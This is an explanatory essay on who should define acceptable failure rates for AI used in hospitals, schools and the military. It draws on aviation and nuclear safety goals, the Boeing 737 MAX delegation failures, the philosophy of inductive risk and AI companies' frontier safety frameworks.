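# Who should define "safe" and "reliable" for AI in medicine, education and the military

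## What "safe enough" means and who could decide it

Language models are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to write text of their own. Hospitals use them to summarise patients' records, schools to tutor pupils and mark work, and armed forces to sift intelligence. The models make mistakes, and no known method prevents them all. Before an institution relies on a model, someone has to decide how often it may fail and which failures are tolerable. Companies, institutions and governments have all made that decision, often without announcing it.

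A hospital that uses a model to write 100,000 clinical summaries a year needs a limit on how many may contain an error serious enough to injure a patient. A limit of one in 1,000 allows 100 such summaries a year, and a limit of one in 100,000 allows one. The right limit may be above zero, because doctors who write summaries by hand at the end of a long shift also make serious errors, and the time a model saves them has some value to other patients. But no one can determine the right limit from the software alone.

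### Four decisions inside one word

When the hospital calls its summariser "safe", it combines four decisions that different people could make. The first is what to measure. An invented diagnosis is plainly an error, but someone has to decide whether an omitted one counts, and whether a wrong date is as serious as a wrong dose. The second is how many summaries to check, from which wards, and against whose reading of the record. The third is the threshold, the stated level of failure or harm above which the hospital may not use the system or must change it. Fourth, a named person or body has to accept the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after all safeguards are in place, for one particular use. One serious error in 10,000 might be acceptable in a clinic where the doctor reads the full record anyway, but not in an emergency department where nobody has time to.

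*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in established risk management, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage and later compares the analysed risk with them. This order matters because a hospital that looks at the test results first will be tempted to set the limit at whatever the product achieved.

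In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose certifying AI systems using a similar separation. A public authority would set an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it applies to, and engineers would then test whether the system stays below that probability. They argue that the developer cannot set it because it expresses what society will tolerate. They also point out that the EU's AI Act, the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST and the Council of Europe's convention on AI all rely on some notion of acceptable risk, but none states it as a number.

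Which thresholds make sense depends partly on what can be measured. By a standard statistical rule, a hospital that wants 95% confidence that serious errors occur in fewer than one summary in 1,000 has to check about 3,000 randomly chosen summaries and find no serious errors. For one in 100,000, it would have to check about 300,000, or three years' output. Levy and Perl's worked example has the same problem on a larger scale. They apply aviation's limit of one failure in a billion operating hours to a car's automatic braking system and propose to verify it with Hoeffding's inequality, which requires more than a billion billion test images at that precision. An authority could adopt such a limit, but it couldn't use this method to find out beforehand whether the product met it.

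Any threshold depends on a risk tolerance, which is how much harm, and of what kind, a person, institution or society is willing to bear for a benefit. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) similarly defines tolerance as the amount of risk that people will withstand, and a threshold as the level above which someone has to act.

Reliability is how consistently a system does its task correctly over repeated use under stated conditions, while safety is freedom from unacceptable harm in a particular use. Suppose a hospital asks a model to summarize only the current admission, and the model always does this correctly. The system is reliable, but its summaries will leave out a penicillin allergy that a doctor recorded five years ago, and a doctor who prescribes from the summary alone could kill the patient. Conversely, a model that gets half of its draft appointment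 letters wrong does little harm if a secretary rewrites them.

### Why one accuracy figure does not settle reliability

The usual headline figure for an AI model is the share of test questions it answers correctly on a single try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) compared that figure with a stricter one. The researchers, all at Google, assembled 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming, in 136 groups of four close variants. Each of 18 models answered every question six times. From those answers, the researchers estimated the chance that a model would answer all four variants in a group correctly on four tries each, or 16 times out of 16. One wrong answer in the six lowers the estimated chance of four correct tries at a question from 100% to 33%.

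The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to be right on all 16 tries, they averaged 85.8%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%. Small gaps between models also grew under this stricter measure, where Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 29.4 percentage points, compared with 6.6 on a single try.

If errors fell at random, a model that is right 97% of the time would give 16 correct answers in a row only about 61% of the time. The leading models do better because their errors cluster on particular questions. Across all the models, Kelly and colleagues traced roughly half of the shortfall to questions that a model failed on all six tries, and half to questions that it sometimes got right. Testing will reveal the tasks that a model always gets wrong, so a hospital can warn its staff about them, but intermittent errors may not appear until the system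 is in use.

These percentages don't estimate how often models fail in ordinary work. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some earlier model had got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, which a model summarising typed notes doesn't have to interpret. Human raters also made mistakes, scoring 90.8% on the original question in each group with one try each.

The researchers also chose to count a refusal to answer as a failure. Without that rule, Claude Opus 5.5 would have scored 67.4% on the stricter measure instead of 63.0%. The rule is reasonable for harmless puzzles. But in a hospital, a summariser that declines to summarise a contradictory record may be doing what the doctors want, and a test that penalised it would favour a model that guesses.

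### Why a threshold is partly a value judgement

Rudner (1953) made the classic argument, from the philosophy of science, in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. No evidence completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. In Rudner's example, we demand, for moral reasons, far more evidence that a drug contains no lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

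Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, objected that scientists need not accept hypotheses at all, since they can report a probability and leave the decision to whoever has to act. The same test results on a polio vaccine might justify giving it to pet monkeys but not to children, and a scientist can't tell from the hypothesis that the vaccine is free from active virus which use somebody has in mind. Rudner had already considered and rejected this proposal, arguing that reporting a probability means accepting the hypothesis that this is the probability.

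Both philosophers hold that acting on uncertain evidence requires a judgment about how bad the mistakes would be, and this agreement matters more for setting thresholds than their dispute does. Jeffrey's vaccine example applies fairly well to AI models, because the developer of a general-purpose model often cannot know whether a customer will use it for party invitations or for drug doses.

The dependence becomes exact under the Bayes criterion, Jeffrey's rule that the rational choice is the act with the greatest expected value. Let *B* be the benefit of a correct summary, *L* the loss from a seriously wrong one and *p* the probability of a serious error. Using the model is better than having no summary only if (1 − *p*)*B* is greater than *pL*, which means *p* must be below *B*/(*B* + *L*). If the hospital judges a serious error to be 10,000 times as bad as a correct summary is good, it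 should tolerate serious errors in no more than about one summary in 10,000. If it judges the error to be 100,000 times as bad, the limit falls to about one in 100,000. Testing can estimate *p* but not the ratio of *L* to *B*. The formula also adds up gains and losses as though they fell on one person, but in the hospital the doctor saves time and the patient suffers the injury.

*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) argues that experts often cannot even measure a risk without making such a judgement. Its main example is a study, published in 1978, in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical dosed rats for two years with dioxin, an industrial pollutant. Pathologists read the same slides of female rats' livers for the original study, for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980 and at the request of the paper industry in 1990, and arrived at different numbers of tumours.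 In 1990 the seven pathologists disagreed among themselves and took majority votes. Their reading led the state of Maine to relax its regulation. A pathologist who wrongly treats borderline growths as harmless makes dioxin look safer and exposes the public to it, while one who wrongly treats them as cancer may burden industry with needless rules. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would not have solved the problem, because they could have recognised the heavily dosed rats from visible damage to the livers.

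Doctors who grade AI summaries also have to judge borderline cases, such as whether a missing blood-pressure reading is a serious omission. A lenient grader and a strict one can therefore report different error rates for the same product, before anyone compares either rate with a threshold. For Douglas, values help decide which errors to risk and how much evidence to demand, but wanting a product to be safe is still no evidence that it is. Some risk researchers reply that a formal decision analysis can confine values to a later step. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) answer in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* that inquiry involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve. The liver slides support this, at least for measurements that rely on expert reading.

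Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and a pioneer of formal risk analysis, held that in a democracy the technologist's role ends with quantifying the risk, according to Khlaaf and West. They report that he regarded technical experts in decision-making positions as a mark of autocracy, and they use his view to criticize today's AI companies. Lynn (1986) reports that most official US documents on cancer risk from the early 1980s made a milder version of the same division. They followed William Lowrance, who assigned the assessment of risk to scientists and saw room for wider participation in managing it. If Douglas is right, the two tasks cannot be fully separated, and a public body that sets a threshold also has to care who measures the risk and how.

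Others argue that experts should set thresholds because the public misjudges risk. They say people fear rare, vivid accidents more than common, dull ones, so a hospital that followed public fears might reject a tool that makes fewer serious errors than its own doctors. This argument has some merit, but experts' judgements can be biased too. *Perceived risk* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1981) analysed biases in the risk judgements of both groups.

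Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1984) argued in *Acceptable Risk*, first published in 1981, that there is no universally acceptable level of risk for experts to discover. People choose among options, each with its own risks, costs and benefits, and the best option depends on what they value and which alternatives they have. Experts can correct a patient who overestimates how often the summariser fails, but a patient who knows the rate and would still rather wait for a doctor's own summary isn't making a mistake. No hospital can poll its patients about every product it buys, so someone will usually have to decide on their behalf.

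### Who could decide

The candidates differ in what they know and in what they have at stake.

| Decider | What they know | What they stand to gain or lose |
|---|---|---|
| Developer: the company that trains the underlying model | How the model behaves across many tests, though often not where customers will use it | Earns more from wide use, and risks its reputation if a failure becomes public |
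| Vendor: the company that sells the finished product, sometimes also the developer | The product, its safeguards and the complaints of earlier customers | Wins sales with a lenient threshold or a flattering measure, and may face lawsuits |
| Adopter: the hospital, school, university or military body that uses the product | Its own patients, pupils or missions, and how its staff really work | Saves time and money, and has to answer for harm on its premises or under its command |
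| Profession: doctors, teachers or officers, acting through boards and associations | What competent work looks like and which errors matter | Protects its standards, and also its members' jobs and authority |
| Regulator | How rival products compare, if it can make companies hand over the evidence | Takes more blame for visible injuries than for benefits that arrive late |
| Legislature | What voters will put up with, and what other public needs compete for the money | Answers to voters at elections, and hears from lobbyists between them |
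| Court | One case in great detail, after the harm | Has no product to sell, but has to wait until somebody sues |
| Affected people: patients, students, soldiers, civilians | What a failure does to a life, though seldom how often the system fails | Suffer the injury if the limit is too loose, and miss the benefit if it is too strict |

The people injured when a system fails are usually outside the companies that know most about how it fails. That gives outsiders a reason to distrust a company's threshold, but it does not prove the threshold wrong. A company worried about its reputation may want a stricter limit than its customers do. The four decisions could also be divided among different bodies. A medical profession could define what counts as a serious error, an outside laboratory could measure it, a regulator could set the limit, and the hospital could accept or refuse the remaining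 risk on a given ward. Ziosi and colleagues note that in US aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents rather than leaving it to individual companies.

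## How aviation and nuclear power set their thresholds

The FAA's limit on catastrophic failures, one per billion flight hours, goes back to a rough calculation that British regulators made for Concorde in the 1960s. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted its safety goals in 1986 after workshops, public comments and a two-year trial. Levy and Perl use the aviation limit as their model for AI, while Khlaaf and West draw mainly on nuclear power.

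### One failure in a billion hours

The derivation appears in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the agency's guidance for aircraft makers. The British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, and roughly estimated that faults in the design of aircraft systems caused 10% of them. They reasoned that Concorde's systems should therefore cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million hours. To prove that, engineers would have had to analyse every hazard on the aircraft and add up the probabilities, which the regulators found impractical. They assumed instead that an aircraft has at most 100 failure conditions that could be catastrophic, and gave each an equal share of the total:

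1 in 1,000,000 × 10% ÷ 100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000

The regulators assumed the 100 rather than counting it. They also started from the accident rate of the day, implicitly judging it tolerable. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the number because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service. Levy and Perl credit the number to decades of expert deliberation and public commitment. They are right about the experts, but no one asked passengers when deriving the number. Passengers showed their acceptance later by continuing to fly.

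A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so no manufacturer can prove with test flights that it meets the limit. Engineers instead estimate how often each part fails and multiply the probabilities of failures that would have to coincide. In one of the FAA's examples, a part has a 5 in 100,000 chance of failing during a flight of two and a half hours, and a second part has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being broken already without anyone knowing. The two coincide on about one flight in two billion. The design still fails the FAA's test because, once the hidden fault is present, a single further failure would cause a catastrophe. That failure occurs twice in 100,000 hours, double the rate the agency allows.

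The number therefore works only alongside other rules. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable. A calculated probability of one in a billion does not meet this requirement if experience shows the failure can happen. Multiplying probabilities also assumes the failures are independent, so engineers have to look for a common cause, such as a fire or a burst tyre, that could disable both parts at once.

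### A thousandth of the risk people already bear

Congress required "adequate protection" from nuclear reactors in 1954 but never defined it. For the next two decades, regulators relied on cautious design rules and did not directly address how safe a reactor had to be, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. Until 1975 they had no method for estimating a plant's overall risk. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission urged the NRC to state its safety philosophy more clearly. The NRC's advisory committee of reactor experts then drafted a set of trial limits and described choosing them as mainly a social and political task.

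The advisers used coal as one benchmark. Pollution from a coal plant kills an estimated 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours it generates, so they proposed that a nuclear plant should cause no more than 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same output, and ideally fewer than two. They also wanted one accident that kills many people to count somewhat more than many smaller accidents with the same total deaths. The Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry body, proposed judging safety improvements worthwhile at up to $100 per unit of radiation exposure avoided, whereas the NRC's drafts used $1,000.

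The NRC finally adopted two numerical objectives, both expressed as a share of risks that people already face:

- For people living within a mile of a plant, the average risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of their risk of death from all other accidents.
- For people living within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1% of their cancer risk from all other causes.

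At the time, accidents killed about one American in 2,000 each year, so the first objective comes to about one death a year for every two million people living near a plant. The NRC reasoned that a 0.1% share would give them no special cause for concern, and that a higher risk would not necessarily be significant. Many industry commenters had asked for a limit of 1%.

The public had several chances to comment. In 1981 the NRC held workshops in Palo Alto, California, and Harpers Ferry, West Virginia, where people from industry, universities and public-interest groups discussed the options. It published a draft for comment in 1982 and a revised version in 1983, which it tried out for two years. During that time it kept the goals out of licensing decisions, and its staff checked whether they would have changed some earlier regulatory decisions. The draft averaged the cancer risk over everyone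 within 50 miles of a plant. The final version used 10 miles, as a staff group and the advisory committee had recommended. The smaller radius is stricter because people who live far away and face little risk no longer lower the average.

The commissioners kept the decision for themselves throughout. Khlaaf and West write that the US has largely set its safety thresholds through broad democratic deliberation among elected representatives, regulators and experts. That description fits the nuclear goals reasonably well, if "deliberation" includes an agency consulting others and then deciding by itself, but it hardly fits the billion-hour limit.

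The goals exclude sabotage because the NRC saw no basis for measuring its probability. The advisers considered a limit on the loss of farmland and water supplies but did not propose one, and the final policy mentions evacuation and contaminated property without setting a numerical limit for either. The goals are also not binding limits. They don't replace the NRC's detailed regulations, and they cannot be the sole basis for granting or refusing a licence.

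### How delegation failed at Boeing

After a public body sets a threshold, someone has to check whether each product meets it. The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees do much of this work on the agency's behalf. For the 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, the FAA let Boeing's employees approve much of the design, eventually including new flight-control software called MCAS.

MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too steeply into the airflow. The software relied on one sensor at a time, and it could activate repeatedly. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a false activation and counteract it within about four seconds, so it rated the failure as less than catastrophic. That rating exempted the failure from both the billion-hour limit and the ban on catastrophic single failures. But in a simulator session in 2012, a Boeing test pilot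 had taken more than 10 seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, with the FAA's agreement.

In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings set off MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX's flight-control software, on a Lion Air flight and an Ethiopian Airlines flight. WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures* records that both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total. Levy and Perl state that no commercial crash has ever been attributed to a failure of software certified under DO-178, aviation's software standard. The 737 MAX crashes are consistent with that claim only because MCAS did what Boeing designed it to do, which means the software was reliable even though it made the aircraft unsafe.

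In *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), the House Transportation Committee, whose Democratic staff carried out the investigation, blamed faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". It also found inherent conflicts of interest in authorising Boeing employees to act for the FAA, Business Jet Traveler reported. In 2016 one such employee raised concerns inside the company, including about repeated MCAS activation, but didn't pass them on to the agency.

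The FAA also made serious misjudgements. In December 2018, after the first crash, an internal FAA analysis estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency had warned pilots about the problem, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing reworked the software.

The official threshold stayed the same, but Boeing's staff decided how severe a failure would be, and that decision determined which limit applied. Similarly, if a regulator capped serious errors by a hospital's AI at one in 10,000 summaries but let the vendor decide which errors were serious, the vendor would have much control over whether its system met the limit.

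There is still a good case for delegation. In March 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told a Senate committee that doing all the work in-house would take roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. The engineers who design a flight-control system also know it better than an inspector who reads about it afterwards, and a regulator that did everything itself might do much of it badly.

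A manufacturer also has its own reasons to avoid accidents. Chauncey Starr, the risk analyst who wanted technologists to leave the final decision to society, made this argument about nuclear power in 1981. According to the NRC history, he thought that a company protecting its investment in a plant could often require more safety than the public would. He thought the regulator should set rules for measures that protected the public but not the plant, such as a remote site, and otherwise check that companies were acting in their own financial interest.

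Boeing had that incentive too. The crashes cost it billions of dollars, according to *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says* (Levin, 2020). Yet the prospect of such losses didn't make Boeing correct its assumption about pilots in time. The incentive is probably weaker for many uses of AI. Plane crashes are widely reported and investigators trace their causes, whereas a patient injured by a faulty summary may never learn that an AI model wrote it.

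Congress kept delegation but tightened it. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, and the FAA to approve the individual employees who act on its behalf. It also bars the agency from delegating decisions on critical design features until it has reviewed the assumptions about how pilots will respond. As the Act also instructed, the FAA's 2024 guidance emphasises that manufacturers should document failure modes and pilots' response times, but the one-in-a-billion figure stayed the same.

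### From aircraft to AI

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, April 2026) adapts the aviation model to AI by separating the public choice of a failure rate from the test of whether a system meets it. Levy and Perl compare that choice to a speed limit, which society sets knowing that some people will die in accidents even if everyone obeys it. They say that no major jurisdiction has yet made such a choice for high-risk AI.

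To test a car's automatic braking system, for example, the tester takes images of pedestrians that the system recognises correctly and makes many randomly altered copies of each, within a range agreed beforehand, to imitate glare, a scratched lens or sensor noise. For each copy, the tester records the system's confidence in the most likely wrong answer. If these values follow a bell curve, or can be transformed to do so, the tester can use the tail of the curve to estimate how often the system would choose the wrong answer, even if it never did in the sample. The tester averages these estimates over many original images and adds a margin for sampling error. The system passes if the result is no higher than the authority's limit.

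This test requires no access to the model's internal workings, so an outside laboratory could run it and repeat it whenever the developer updated the model. The developer would also know the limit before seeing its score.

But the method is far less precise than aviation's threshold requires. Its estimates were off by less than 1% when compared with exact calculations on small networks. In a test that changed single characters in text, it estimated that a language model would give a stable answer 94.44% of the time, when the true figure was 94.61%. An error of that size is tolerable if the limit is one failure in 20, but it's too large to show whether a system fails once in 1,000 uses or once in a million.

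Levy and Perl acknowledge that the formal guarantee often does not hold for language models when typing errors vary the input, because the confidence values do not follow a bell curve. Checking every possible variation would avoid the problem, but is practical only for very small networks. The certificate also doesn't cover deliberate attacks or kinds of input that the authority did not foresee.

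That last gap matters most for open-ended tasks. A braking system has one job, while doctors may ask a language model to summarise a record, check a dose and draft a letter. In an article republished by Stuff, two McGill University researchers concede that AI in general is hard to license because it covers so many technologies, but they say a regulator can still make separate decisions, such as whether to allow a particular model in hospitals or courts. This seems right, and it suggests that an authority should set limits for each use, such as summarising discharge notes, rather than for a model as a whole.

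AI failures are also harder to count than crashes. Even the braking example has this problem, because it compares aviation's limit per operating hour with an error rate per altered image. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second takes 108,000 an hour, so a system that misread one picture in a billion would misread one about every 9,000 hours. Whether a misread picture counts as a failure depends on whether the car brakes anyway. To check a medical summary for errors, someone would have to read the patient's whole record.

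Aviation's practice of multiplying probabilities may not transfer to AI either. If a hospital had a second model check the first one's summaries, and each missed one serious error in 100, both would miss only one in 10,000, provided they made their mistakes independently. If both misread the same ambiguous abbreviation, the second check would add little.

The British regulators had an accident rate to start from, but nobody has a comparable record for AI. Levy and Perl admit this for tasks that used to depend on human instinct, such as emergency triage. The NRC also had little experience of severe accidents, so it wrote its limit as a fraction of the other risks people already faced, then used engineering models to estimate whether nuclear plants met it. A health regulator could similarly cap the harm that AI summaries add at some fraction of the harm patients already suffer from summaries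 written by doctors.

Suppose one in 1,000 of the doctors' summaries injures a patient. A cap of 0.1% of that rate would allow the model to add one injury per million summaries. Confirming a rate below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean summaries, so a hospital would have to check about three million to confirm a rate below one in a million. At 100,000 summaries a year, that is 30 years' output. The regulator would have to raise the cap or pool results from many hospitals. A higher cap might be reasonable anyway, because a patient may gain directly from a faster summary.

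Khlaaf and West reject average human performance as a safety threshold, at least for military systems, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. This is a good reason not to assume that a model with a doctor's error rate is as safe as a doctor, but it is a less persuasive objection to a cap on added harm. The NRC could compare reactor accidents with car crashes, despite how different they are, because it compared the chance of dying from each. It is harder to estimate a model's risk for such a comparison when its worst failures are rare and unfamiliar.

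The authority also needs to keep control of the test conditions. Levy and Perl would have regulators and developers define the range of inputs together, since developers know what their systems will encounter. This makes sense for the same reason delegation does, and it carries the same risk. For example, a developer could pass a braking test without improving the brakes by persuading the regulator to leave out heavy rain.

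### Asking the public for a number

Levy and Perl call for structured public deliberation on failure rates for high-risk uses of AI. Standards bodies would then turn the agreed rates into technical standards. Levy and Perl say the process would have to create a consensus in areas like triage, where none exists yet. They require the process to be public and defensible to the people affected, but do not otherwise specify how it should work.

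In its Collective Constitutional AI project, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, invited about 1,000 Americans to help write rules for a version of Claude. They helped decide how the model should behave, but not how often it could fail. The McGill researchers whose article Stuff republished cite the project as an experiment in public participation, but warn that such exercises seldom change decisions. Organisers typically bring the public in late, ask narrow questions and keep control of the outcome, which the researchers call "participation-washing".

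Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had more power when they debated recombinant DNA research, in which scientists combine genes from different organisms. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* describes how the city set up a review board in 1976, after biologists had written their own safety recommendations and the federal government had based its guidelines on them. The board met in public twice a week that autumn. Scientists from Harvard and MIT explained their experiments to non-specialists and debated rival safety rules, knowing that the city might ban the work if the board failed to agree on rules acceptable to the council. The residents asked for a biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections, which went beyond the federal requirements, and the council passed an ordinance in February 1977.

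Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry. The essay gives public participation some of the credit for building trust, although having Harvard and MIT in the city must have helped too. The ordinance at least did not drive the industry away. But the board chose precautions and never had to say how many leaks would be tolerable. A panel of patients might likewise find it easier to insist that a doctor check every AI-written drug dose than to choose between one serious error in 10,000 and one in 100,000.

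## What AI companies themselves define as safe

Levy and Perl found no major jurisdiction that has set an acceptable failure rate for high-risk AI. Meanwhile, developers have written their own rules. Their frontier safety frameworks describe what they will do if a model becomes capable enough to help cause a catastrophe, such as an attack with a biological weapon. Their usage policies set out what customers may do with a model, including in medicine, education and war.

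### The case for letting developers decide

Developers can test a model before anyone outside the company has seen it. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of testing.

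OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published 11 days later, describes how the company slowed its work that summer. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, on the latest models it meant to release. It also paused its largest planned training run and expanded its monitoring, which takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. A regulator would have struggled to move that fast; the NRC took seven years after Three Mile Island to adopt its safety goals.

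The episode also shows that a company can't foresee every risk. OpenAI slowed down partly because of an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. After the incident, it paused work that let models run code or reach the internet. It acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools.

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) advises each organisation in the supply chain to take on the risk-management tasks for which it has much better information or abilities than the others. It also tells developers to set thresholds for unacceptable risk. Dividing the tasks this way is sensible, but it doesn't give developers every decision. OpenAI knows more than any hospital about how its models behave across many kinds of conversation, while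 the hospital knows whether its doctors have time to read the full record.

Developers have reasons to be careful, too. A company whose model injures people can lose customers and face lawsuits. California's SB 53 also allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own published framework. A developer can also refuse uses that the law permits, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons.

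Finally, companies can correct their rules quickly. Anthropic issued nine versions of its framework between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. The drawback is that companies can also loosen their rules quickly, as the version history in Anthropic (2026) shows. In 2024 the company admitted finishing a round of tests three days after its own three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushed tests would be worse. In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that one of its security standards had to withstand, and called this a minor revision. Both changes may have been reasonable, but a hospital that missed an inspection could not normally double the time between inspections.

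### Thresholds for catastrophes

Twelve companies have published frontier safety frameworks since an AI summit in Seoul in 2024. Most rely on capability thresholds. A company tests whether its model can do something dangerous, such as guide an amateur through making a chemical weapon. If it can, the company adds safeguards, and some companies promise to pause if the safeguards are inadequate.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only risks of severe harm, and *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains its two capability levels. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the newest of the four frameworks in the table. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025, revised 2026), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues, quotes the relevant passages from Google DeepMind and xAI.

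| Company and version | What triggers stricter safeguards | What harm it has in mind | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High" capability, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, or "Critical" capability, which could open new ones | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | The company's leadership, though the board can reverse it |
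| Anthropic, July 2026 | Specific abilities, such as significantly helping people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons | The most severe harms, such as threats to human existence | The chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "Critical capability levels" in areas such as cyberattacks | A "heightened risk of severe harm", with neither term defined | An "appropriate governance function", which it does not name |
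| xAI, August 2025 | No specific capability levels, since xAI removed those in its draft | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism | Unclear |

None of the four companies states what probability of such a disaster it would accept. A complete risk tolerance specifies both a probability and a level of harm, as in Stelling and colleagues' example of a chance below 1% a year of causing more than $500 million in economic damage. OpenAI and xAI specify only the level of harm. OpenAI's definition starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, and xAI's at about a hundred deaths.

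The companies did not write these frameworks to cover ordinary errors. A model that omits penicillin allergies from medical summaries or gives good essays failing grades does not cross any of the thresholds, no matter how often it makes these mistakes.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic's framework originally committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause even if competitors continued. It argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

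The argument is plausible, but it is also a reason not to leave the decision to companies. If a developer would accept a stricter limit only when its rivals did the same, somebody needs authority over all of them. Anthropic largely agrees, writing that third parties should ideally decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and which of those arguments are good enough.

Anthropic's executives currently decide what counts as safe for its models. The company must commission an outside review if a risk report covers a model that crosses its threshold for automating AI research and the public version of the report omits important information. The reviewers may publish their disagreements, but Anthropic's policy gives them no veto. Each year, a third party separately checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but does not judge the outcomes.

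### Who gets asked about risk tolerance

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored all 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the whole process. A score of 0% means a company does not mention a practice, and 100% means it meets the highest possible standard.

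Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so some of the gaps come from choices rather than a lack of known methods.

One criterion is whether a developer consults the public, or seeks guidance from regulators where it is available, when deciding how much risk to tolerate. Eleven of the 12 companies scored 0%. Google DeepMind scored 10% for mentioning "relevant high-quality research" and "information shared through industry forums". Neither is a consultation with the public or a regulator, so that score seems too high.

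The criterion on consulting the public hardly affects the ranking, because it makes up about 0.9% of the total score under the published weights. Anthropic's first place therefore doesn't show whether it asked anyone outside the company how much risk to take.

The overall scores warrant caution. Three of the researchers had helped write the risk-management framework from which they derived their criteria. SaferAI also contributed to the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates that came third. SaferAI gave Meta 21%, whereas another rating project, AI Lab Watch, gave it 5%, partly because AI Lab Watch also counted what companies did outside their frameworks.

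The finding about consultation is more robust because it depends mostly on whether a company mentions the practice at all. It still covers only what companies wrote in these documents, and a company might consult regulators without saying so. The study scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, which the company has since replaced. The main text of version 3.4 adds outside reviewers but includes no plan to ask the public what risk is acceptable.

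Some companies have also made their promises vaguer. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework set one threshold at a substantial acceleration of AI research, such as a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate. The next version compared the acceleration only with "historical rates". xAI's draft committed the company to outside testing of its safeguards, while the final version said only that it "may" give outside testers fuller versions of its publications. Stelling and colleagues point out that such changes may reflect learning, but outsiders can't tell unless the company explains them.

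According to Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, two recent laws, the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, call for risk assessments but largely do not specify the methods. The EU's code of practice for developers requires "state of the art" methods without defining them, and experts do not agree on which methods qualify. SB 53 also penalises companies for breaking their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise less.

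### Safe compared with what?

Capability thresholds are based on what a model can do, which is only a rough guide to how much harm it will cause. Ziosi and colleagues argue that companies often neglect the circumstances in which people use a model, including who might want to misuse it. If criminals become better at exploiting AI, the danger can grow even if the model stays the same. A company relying on a capability threshold would miss that change unless it also tracked what criminals were able to do.

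The same problem would arise if a hospital judged its summariser by the model's score on a medical exam. The exam would measure what the model knows, but the harm would also depend on how badly the records were scanned and whether anyone checked the summary. Ziosi and colleagues add that capability thresholds suit some harms particularly poorly, such as violations of fundamental rights, because a test of the model's performance may not reveal them.

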